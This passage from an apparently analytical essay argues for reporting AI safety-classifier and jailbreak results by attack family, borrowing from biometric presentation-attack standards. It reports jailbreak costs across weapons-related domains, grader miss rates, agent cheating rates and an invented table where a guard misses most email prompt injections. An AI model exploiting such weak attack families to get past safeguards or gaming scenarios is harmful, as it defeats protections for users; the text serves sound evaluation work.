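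| Domain | Cost for Grok 4.5 | Cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Successes missed by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | 5 of 44 (11%) |

A cost over $14,200 means that no jailbreak tested was universal in that domain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have this result in all five domains. All four models have it in biology, but they differ greatly in the other four domains.

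FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), omits this distinction and describes $58 as enough for an attack that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

The biology result also depends on the grader. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and published the grader's errors by domain, with counts and confidence intervals, which few evaluators do. The grader missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall but a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate must be lower for some attacks, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an earlier model,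 Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cyber would be.

Timm and colleagues argue that the grader's errors don't affect comparisons between models. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. But there is no miss rate for the stronger developers, because the team labelled 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after review, counted no successful jailbreaks. That supports the finding that these models are hard to jailbreak, but it doesn't show how well the grader would recognise a successful jailbreak of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only one of the four headline models in the labelled sample, since the other three came out later.

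The review raised the grader's measured accuracy, its agreement with human labels, from 86% to 89%. Reviewers who saw neither verdict relabelled the 84 responses where the grader and the first human label disagreed. They reversed 18 of the human labels, including all five successes that the first labellers had recorded for GPT-5.5. Some of the first labels were probably wrong, but the review could only increase agreement because the reviewers did not recheck responses where the grader and the labeller agreed.

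### Other public trackers

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports chemical and biological misuse separately. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a single jailbreak attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. Each benchmark's overall score combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

The tracker's overview gives each AI agent's mean cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The mean is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. A mean of 0.8% could come from cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario, and a mean of 8.0% from cheating in every run of two scenarios, with no cheating in the rest. Someone using an agent for a particular kind of work needs the result for the scenario closest to that work.

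Gray Swan also publishes figures from public red-teaming, in which 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The 2.8% average therefore includes many attempts by people who never got past a safeguard, and it probably understates a skilled attacker's success rate.

Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark has just over 1,000 adversarial prompts in three domains. It measures whether safeguards prevent harmful answers and whether they allow helpful ones. One domain combines chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, so a single score for it would hide a difference like the one FAR.AI found between biology and the other four.

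Safety results can't be compared when developers choose different tests. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results for 24 models on five safety benchmarks before running all five themselves. For 13 of the models, neither the developer nor the benchmarks' creators had published a result on any of the five. The benchmarks range from 100 to 58,492 items, so a score pooled over all the items would mostly reflect the largest benchmark, which tests social bias.

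### What official and voluntary guidance asks for

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, and keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results and metrics. That documentation is for regulators, so the Act doesn't guarantee public access to it. The Act also doesn't specifically require recall by attack family or false-positive rates by type of harmless prompt.

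The Act does require subgroup results for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, whose documentation has to cover "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". A similar requirement for safety classifiers would need to cover groups of prompts as well as groups of people.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. They also agree to run rigorous evaluations, but they choose the subgroups themselves.

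*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan, beginning with a clear statement of what the safeguards have to achieve. This guidance is also voluntary, and it covers the whole case for a set of safeguards, of which a classifier's test results are only one part. A developer could use the first step to set a minimum recall for every attack family, but would have to choose the families and the minimum itself.

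In the United States, the standards agency NIST published guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models in 2026, and it too is voluntary.

The most detailed reporting checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) by McCaslin and colleagues, is a voluntary standard for capability evaluations. It sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. A developer could follow it closely without reporting anything about the classifiers that are supposed to block such help.

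Guidance on severity is missing too. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed one for discussion. Until developers share a definition, one company's 94% recall on "high-priority" conversations can't be compared with another company's figure for "severe" ones.

A developer that publishes only a pooled score in its system card may still have examined the subgroups. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with STREAM, notes that several companies already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. However, customers and independent researchers can't check subgroup results that aren't public.

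## Rules for reporting by subgroup, and the objections

Testers of fingerprint readers and face scanners already measure security separately for each type of attack. Their methods are a useful precedent for safety classifiers and also show the drawbacks of requiring separate measurements.

### A precedent from biometric testing

A face scanner has to tell a living person from a photo, a mask or a video. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023) calls an attempt to fool a biometric system like this a presentation attack, and sorts the fakes into species. The fakes in a species are produced the same way but copy different people's features. A set of false fingerprints made with one recipe is an example. A species is therefore much like an attack family.

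ISO defines the main error rate for one species at a time. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with a given species that the detector accepts as genuine, or one minus recall. A second measure reports the worst case:

APCER_AP = the APCER of the most successful species within a given attack potential

Attack potential describes the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation, so the detector's worst result on paper masks can be reported separately from its worst result on custom-made silicone masks. The equivalent of the false-positive rate is the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), the share of genuine attempts that the detector mistakes for attacks.

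ISO uses two imaginary systems to explain why rates should be reported separately. Each is tested 100 times on each of ten species of attack. System 1 detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall rate of 90%. System 2 detects 85% of the attacks from each species, so its overall rate is 85%. ISO considers System 1 worse in a security analysis, because anyone who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. System 1 would be better only if something else kept attackers from using that species.

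ISO also warns against reading too much into the worst case. A tester could define tens of thousands of species of false fingerprint from known materials alone, and error rates on one set don't necessarily apply to another. A more skilled tester may also succeed more often with the same species.

The standard sets no pass mark, as the test laboratory iBeta explains to clients in *PAD Testing* (2022). Certification schemes set their own limits. For example, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes login without passwords, gives the current rules for its scheme in *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

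| Scheme | Species tested | Share of attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | 6 | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | 5 | 1% |
| FIDO biometric component, lower levels | 14 | 15% for each species |
| FIDO biometric component, higher levels | 14 | 7% for each species |
| FIDO face verification | 14 | 7% for each species and under 4% overall |

iBeta's guide credits its levels to ISO, but VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* calls this the industry's most repeated mistake. The levels are iBeta's own. The guide lists iBeta's limits next to the total number of attacks and doesn't say that they apply to each species. At Level 2, a 1% limit on 750 attacks would allow seven successes. If all seven came from the same species, with 150 attacks, that species would have a success rate of 4.7%.

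FIDO's face verification rules limit attack successes both for each species and across all species, and each limit rules out results the other allows. Suppose a test has 150 attacks from each of 14 species, the numbers iBeta gives for FIDO's component certification. The pooled limit alone would allow 83 successes out of 2,100, and all of them could come from one species, a success rate of 55% for that species. The limit for each species allows at most 10 successes out of 150, but on its own it would allow that many from every species, or 6.7% overall.

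The rules have become stricter. According to the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), a draft rule from January 2018 required a success rate under 20% for five of six easier species and three of four harder ones, and under 50% for the rest. By 2021, every species had to meet the same limit. The final draft of a related ISO standard for mobile devices raises the recommended minimum number of species from three to six.

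Testers also add harder attacks. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that iBeta launched a Level 3 test for sophisticated, targeted attacks. When the first company passed, iBeta's sales director said several others were still trying, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

### Nine candidate rules

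Safety evaluations could adopt rules from biometric testing, medicine and research on safety classifiers. A few other rules are inferences from the evidence on pooling. In the table, "direct" means someone has recommended the rule for safety classifiers or graders, and "adapted" means it comes from another field.

| Rule | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the subgroups before testing | Adapted from STARD, the medical reporting checklist | The list may omit an unexpected weakness |
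| Publish counts for each subgroup, not only rates | Adapted from STARD, which asks for one table of counts per study | Almost none |
| Give recall at a stated false-positive rate, measured on realistic traffic | Direct: Tehabsim and colleagues | Access to user traffic |
| Put worst-subgroup recall, with its interval, beside any pooled score | Adapted from ISO and FIDO Alliance; the interval is an inference | Small subgroups can look bad by chance |
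| Declare the weights behind an average | Inference | One sentence |
| Show every subgroup's result, or a prediction interval if there are many | Adapted from medical meta-analysis | Longer tables |
| Hold out whole datasets | Direct: Fomin | Retraining once per dataset |
| Check the labels within each subgroup | Inference | Human labelling |
| Account for every dropped item | Direct for graders: Bin Safi | Almost none |

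Naming subgroups in advance stops an evaluator from searching the results for a favourable division. Bin Safi similarly registered a revised check for graders that never use a label before grading a new set of responses. Weaknesses found later need retesting on new prompts. Reporting counts lets readers recalculate the results, and FIDO requires laboratories to report the number and description of the species and the number of attacks.

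Recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same operating point. In a public letter, iBeta (2025) reports that none of 900 attacks fooled an iris scanner, but leaves the error rate for genuine users to a separate final report. Biometric Update's *Daon and Innovatrics each ace biometric PAD tests by iBeta* describes two products that detected 100% of attacks with the BPCER, the rate at which a system rejects genuine users, set at 15%, or about one in seven.

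FIDO requires the vendor to fix one threshold for the whole test, including attacks and genuine users. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each attack family, along with the false-positive rate measured on traffic like the deployed system's. They favour a 1% limit on false positives and keep 5% for comparison with earlier work. Outside evaluators rarely have a company's traffic, so they have to use public collections such as WildChat, where the "harmless" labels are assigned automatically.

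**The worst subgroup and the average.** ISO's worst-case measure and FIDO's paired limits are precedents for reporting the lowest recall beside the pooled one, but not for including the confidence interval. FIDO applies a confidence bound to false rejections, but it compares the attack success rate for each species directly with the limit. A safety evaluation should include the interval because attack families vary so much in size. It should also declare the weights used in an average, because nobody can interpret or recalculate the average without them.

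**Spread and unfamiliar attacks.** Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) combine two of the rules in *VISER*, a study of iris scanners. They trained detectors on all but one type of fake or abnormal eye and tested them on the type left out. They also tried guiding the training with records of where people first looked when judging the same images. The table gives the share of each left-out type that got past the detectors at a threshold that rejected 1% of genuine eyes.

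| Type left out of training | Standard training | Training guided by eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Printed irises | 55% | 19% |
| Diseased eyes | 94% | 90% |
| Eyes after death | 83% | 89% |
| Synthetic images | 98% | 84% |
| Printed irises with textured contact lenses | 23% | 39% |
| Textured contact lenses | 92% | 86% |
| Artificial eyes | 99% | 63% |
| Average | 78% | 67% |

A standard detector trained on every type missed only 0.7%, although it had far more training images. Eye tracking gave the best average of the methods tested, but it made detection worse for two of the seven types. Dowling and colleagues publish the results for every type and use a random-effects analysis to allow for differences between types, but they still rank the methods by average. The standard detector would be a better choice for someone who mainly expects printed irises with contact lenses.

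The rule about holding out datasets applies mainly to developers. An outside evaluator can instead test a product on attacks collected after its release.

Errors in labels can be concentrated in one subgroup. When people checked a sample of Bin Safi's responses, they agreed with less than half of the reference grader's "evasive" labels. Changes to the labelling rules also matter. Three that Bin Safi made after one grader had labelled the responses raised that grader's share of non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, though the responses were the same. Checking a random sample from each subgroup would reveal concentrated errors, but it would require more human labelling.

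FIDO lets testers exclude genuine users' data only for reasons set in advance that don't depend on the system's scores. If the system can't scan a fake, FIDO doesn't count this as a successful attack, but if it can't scan a genuine user on any attempt, FIDO counts a false rejection. Both ways of counting failed scans suit a device that stays locked when a scan fails, but they would be wrong for a chat system that lets prompts through when its classifier times out.

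### A specimen table

Suppose a developer tests a guard model with a threshold chosen in advance to flag 1% of real traffic. The system lets a prompt through if the guard times out, so timeouts on harmful prompts count as misses. A reviewer has checked 50 labels from each subgroup. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval | Timeouts | Labels upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
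| **Harmful** | | | | | |
| Direct requests | 1,188 of 1,200 | 99% | 98% to 99% | 0 | 50 of 50 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 380 of 400 | 95% | 92% to 97% | 0 | 49 of 50 |
| Translated requests | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% | 0 | 38 of 50 |
| Attacks over several turns | 132 of 150 | 88% | 82% to 92% | 12 | 48 of 50 |
| Injections in emails | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% | 0 | 49 of 50 |
| All harmful prompts | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% | 94% to 96% | 12 | 234 of 250 |
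| **Harmless** | | | | | |
| Everyday conversations | 36 of 9,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0 | 50 of 50 |
| Computer security questions | 24 of 600 | 4% | 2.7% to 5.9% | 0 | 49 of 50 |
| Biology questions | 12 of 300 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.9% | 0 | 50 of 50 |
| Ordinary emails | 28 of 100 | 28% | 20% to 37% | 0 | 50 of 50 |
| All harmless prompts | 100 of 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0 | 199 of 200 |

The pooled lines show 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A buyer who requires at least 90% recall at that rate would accept the guard for any product.

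The other lines lead to different decisions for different products. An email assistant shouldn't use this guard, because it misses most injections and flags more than a quarter of ordinary emails. Moving the threshold would improve one of those figures and worsen the other. If 80% of the attacks on the assistant were email injections and the rest were direct requests, recall would be about 52%. A chat service that doesn't process emails could still use the guard.

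The last two columns change the interpretation of two other results. Of the 18 missed multi-turn attacks, 12 were timeouts, so a faster server might help more than a better classifier. Excluding those 12 prompts would have raised recall on these attacks from 88% to 96%.

The 90% recall on translated requests is less reliable than it looks. If the reviewer's sample is typical, only 152 of the 200 requests are really harmful, so at least 28 of the 180 flags are false alarms. The 1% false-positive rate doesn't include these false alarms because the harmless half of the table has no translated prompts.

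### Would the results help attackers?

Attackers who read a published table like this would learn to use email injections. ISO's example depends on the same danger, since System 1 becomes the worse choice once attackers know about the tenth species.

Biometric schemes deal with this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. FIDO's laboratories record the attack success rate for every species. They also keep a log of every attempt, which FIDO can inspect on request but the vendor never receives. The public certificate is much shorter. For example, the one the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued for iProov's face verification gives a single attack success rate, 0.00%. Zero is the only pooled rate that can't hide a weaker result for one of the tested species. Bin Safi similarly published the labels and grading instructions but restricted access to the models' responses.

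A developer could give independent evaluators the full table and publish only the number of attack families, the pooled recall and the lowest recall, without naming the family. But a customer building an email assistant needs to know that the 40% refers to emails. The developer could give customers the results for their own kind of traffic under a confidentiality agreement, and publish them once it has fixed the weakness.

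Secrecy does little to protect an open-weight guard, which attackers can test privately, so withholding its results mainly keeps them from users.

The objection rules out requiring every developer to publish every named weakness immediately, but it doesn't justify leaving a weakness unmeasured or hiding it from independent evaluators. Someone other than the developer should decide what stays private, because people inside a company may not be able to tell a security risk from an embarrassing result.

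### Could developers choose flattering subgroups?

The developer in the example could combine translated requests and email injections into a group called "unusual formats". The guard caught 200 of those 250 prompts, or 80%, so the lowest recall in the table would rise from 40% to 80%.

Naming the groups in advance helps only if the developer doesn't already know the weak spots. At iBeta, staff, not clients, decide which attack species suit each product, and in a FIDO test four of the 14 species must be tailored to the system. An outside body could likewise define a common set of attack families for safety classifiers and let the evaluator add some that suit the product.

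Other settings, such as the random seed, can also make a result look better than it should. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the jailbreak detector MTK with about 50 seeds, which determine its reference prompts, among other things. The seed in the released code had the highest mean AUROC on three of the four chat models and the second highest on the other. They draw no conclusion about why. With every seed they tested, recall was below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts, so the detector's uneven coverage did not depend on an unlucky seed.

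Developers may be able to game subgroup scores, but they can raise a pooled score even more easily by adding direct requests to the test set. The risk of gaming is a reason to keep subgroup reporting and make its rules stricter, by having outsiders choose some of the subgroups and requiring results from several seeds.

### Would small subgroups cause false alarms?

A classifier that must meet a limit for every subgroup has many chances to fail. Suppose a face scanner's true attack success rate is 5% for each of 14 species, below FIDO's stricter limit of 7%. With 150 independent attacks per species, its measured rate has a 13% chance of exceeding the limit for a given species and an 86% chance of exceeding it for at least one. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of exceeding the limit for any species would be under 1%. FIDO expects vendors to allow for this by aiming well below the limit.

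FIDO's optional comparison of demographic groups uses a limit that allows for chance. Each group has at least 50 people, and the false-rejection rate must be below 6% in every group. FIDO used simulations to choose 6%, so that a group would have less than a 5% chance of appearing different when it wasn't. Evaluators of safety classifiers could set their limits the same way.

Graders add more noise. Bin Safi's reference grader labelled each response three times, and the labels disagreed on 12.1% of one set of responses and 9.9% of another. The errors largely cancelled out over 900 responses, but they may not cancel out in a family of 20.

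This objection narrows the rule about the worst subgroup. Evaluators can publish counts for every family but base a pass or fail only on families with enough prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues require at least 50 when they count severe gaps. A low result in a smaller family should lead to more testing. The objection also rules out using a prediction interval when there are only a few families.

### Who pays for the extra tests?

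ISO notes that the number of attacks needed for a statistically sound test grows in proportion to the number of species. iBeta estimates four to six weeks for its Level 1 test, with 900 attacks on a detector tested alone, and two to three months for FIDO's test, which has 2,100 attacks and also measures ordinary accuracy. A large company can handle that delay more easily than a small one.

Running a text classifier on a few thousand prompts costs much less than making masks and recruiting people to wear them. Most of the money goes to writing new attacks, checking labels and retraining the classifier for each held-out dataset. A small developer could spend less by using a shared test set, though attackers and competitors would eventually learn the contents of a public one. An independent body could keep part of the set private and run the tests for everyone.

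Several of the rules need no new data, because counts, thresholds, weights and dropped items are already in the evaluator's records. Bin Safi, an independent researcher, proposes eight disclosures for any reported jailbreak rate, including the grader's exact instructions, the number of times it used each label, and how any human checks were done. Bin Safi's own study meets seven of them. It doesn't give the size of every grader because some companies don't disclose it.

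Developers short of money could follow the example of FIDO's cheaper certification levels, which reduce the number of people in the test of ordinary accuracy from 245 to 25 but keep all 14 attack species and the same 15 people for the attack tests. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to use fewer direct requests before leaving out any attack family. A plausible minimum for small developers is the free disclosures plus a modest test on each family. Held-out datasets and large label checks would be expected only from companies whose classifiers protect many users or guard against the most serious harms.

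### Don't users need one number?

Most customers won't study results for twelve attack families for each of five products. They need a quick way to compare the products, and a pooled score provides one. This objection is sufficient reason to reject any rule that would replace all summaries with a table.

The summary can be a grade instead of an average. A customer who buys a FIDO-certified component can look only at its certification level, but the product had to meet a limit on every attack species to earn that level, so strong results on easy attacks can't make up for a failure on a hard one. A similar grade for safety classifiers could require, for example, 90% recall overall and 80% on each family that is large enough, at a 1% false-positive rate. The guard in the specimen table would fail this standard for use with email.

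A grade still leaves out differences that matter to some customers. Two guards could both pass even though one catches far more translated attacks. A grade also relies on the threshold suiting the customer's traffic, so it should come with the false-positive rate and a link to the fuller results.

### What about severity and other defences?

Worst-subgroup recall doesn't account for the severity of a miss or the other safeguards around the classifier. ISO allows for differences between attackers by finding the worst species within each attack potential, but it doesn't rank harms. Safety evaluators would need to add a ranking, for example with severity tiers like HaloGuard's. Because of this objection, they shouldn't set a single minimum recall for every kind of harm. A minimum high enough for weapons requests would make an insult filter flag far too many harmless messages.

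ISO offers a clearer precedent for handling other defences. APCER measures the detector alone. For a complete system that checks a person's identity, ISO uses the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which counts an attack as a success only if the whole system accepts it. A fake fingerprint that gets past the detector but doesn't match the owner's print doesn't count. FIDO bases its limits on this rate.

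AI developers could report both the classifier's recall and the share of attacks that obtain harmful content from the whole system for each attack family. The share of successful attacks is the better guide to present risk, but developers also need the recall figure to see how much the system depends on its other safeguards before they change the model or remove a filter.
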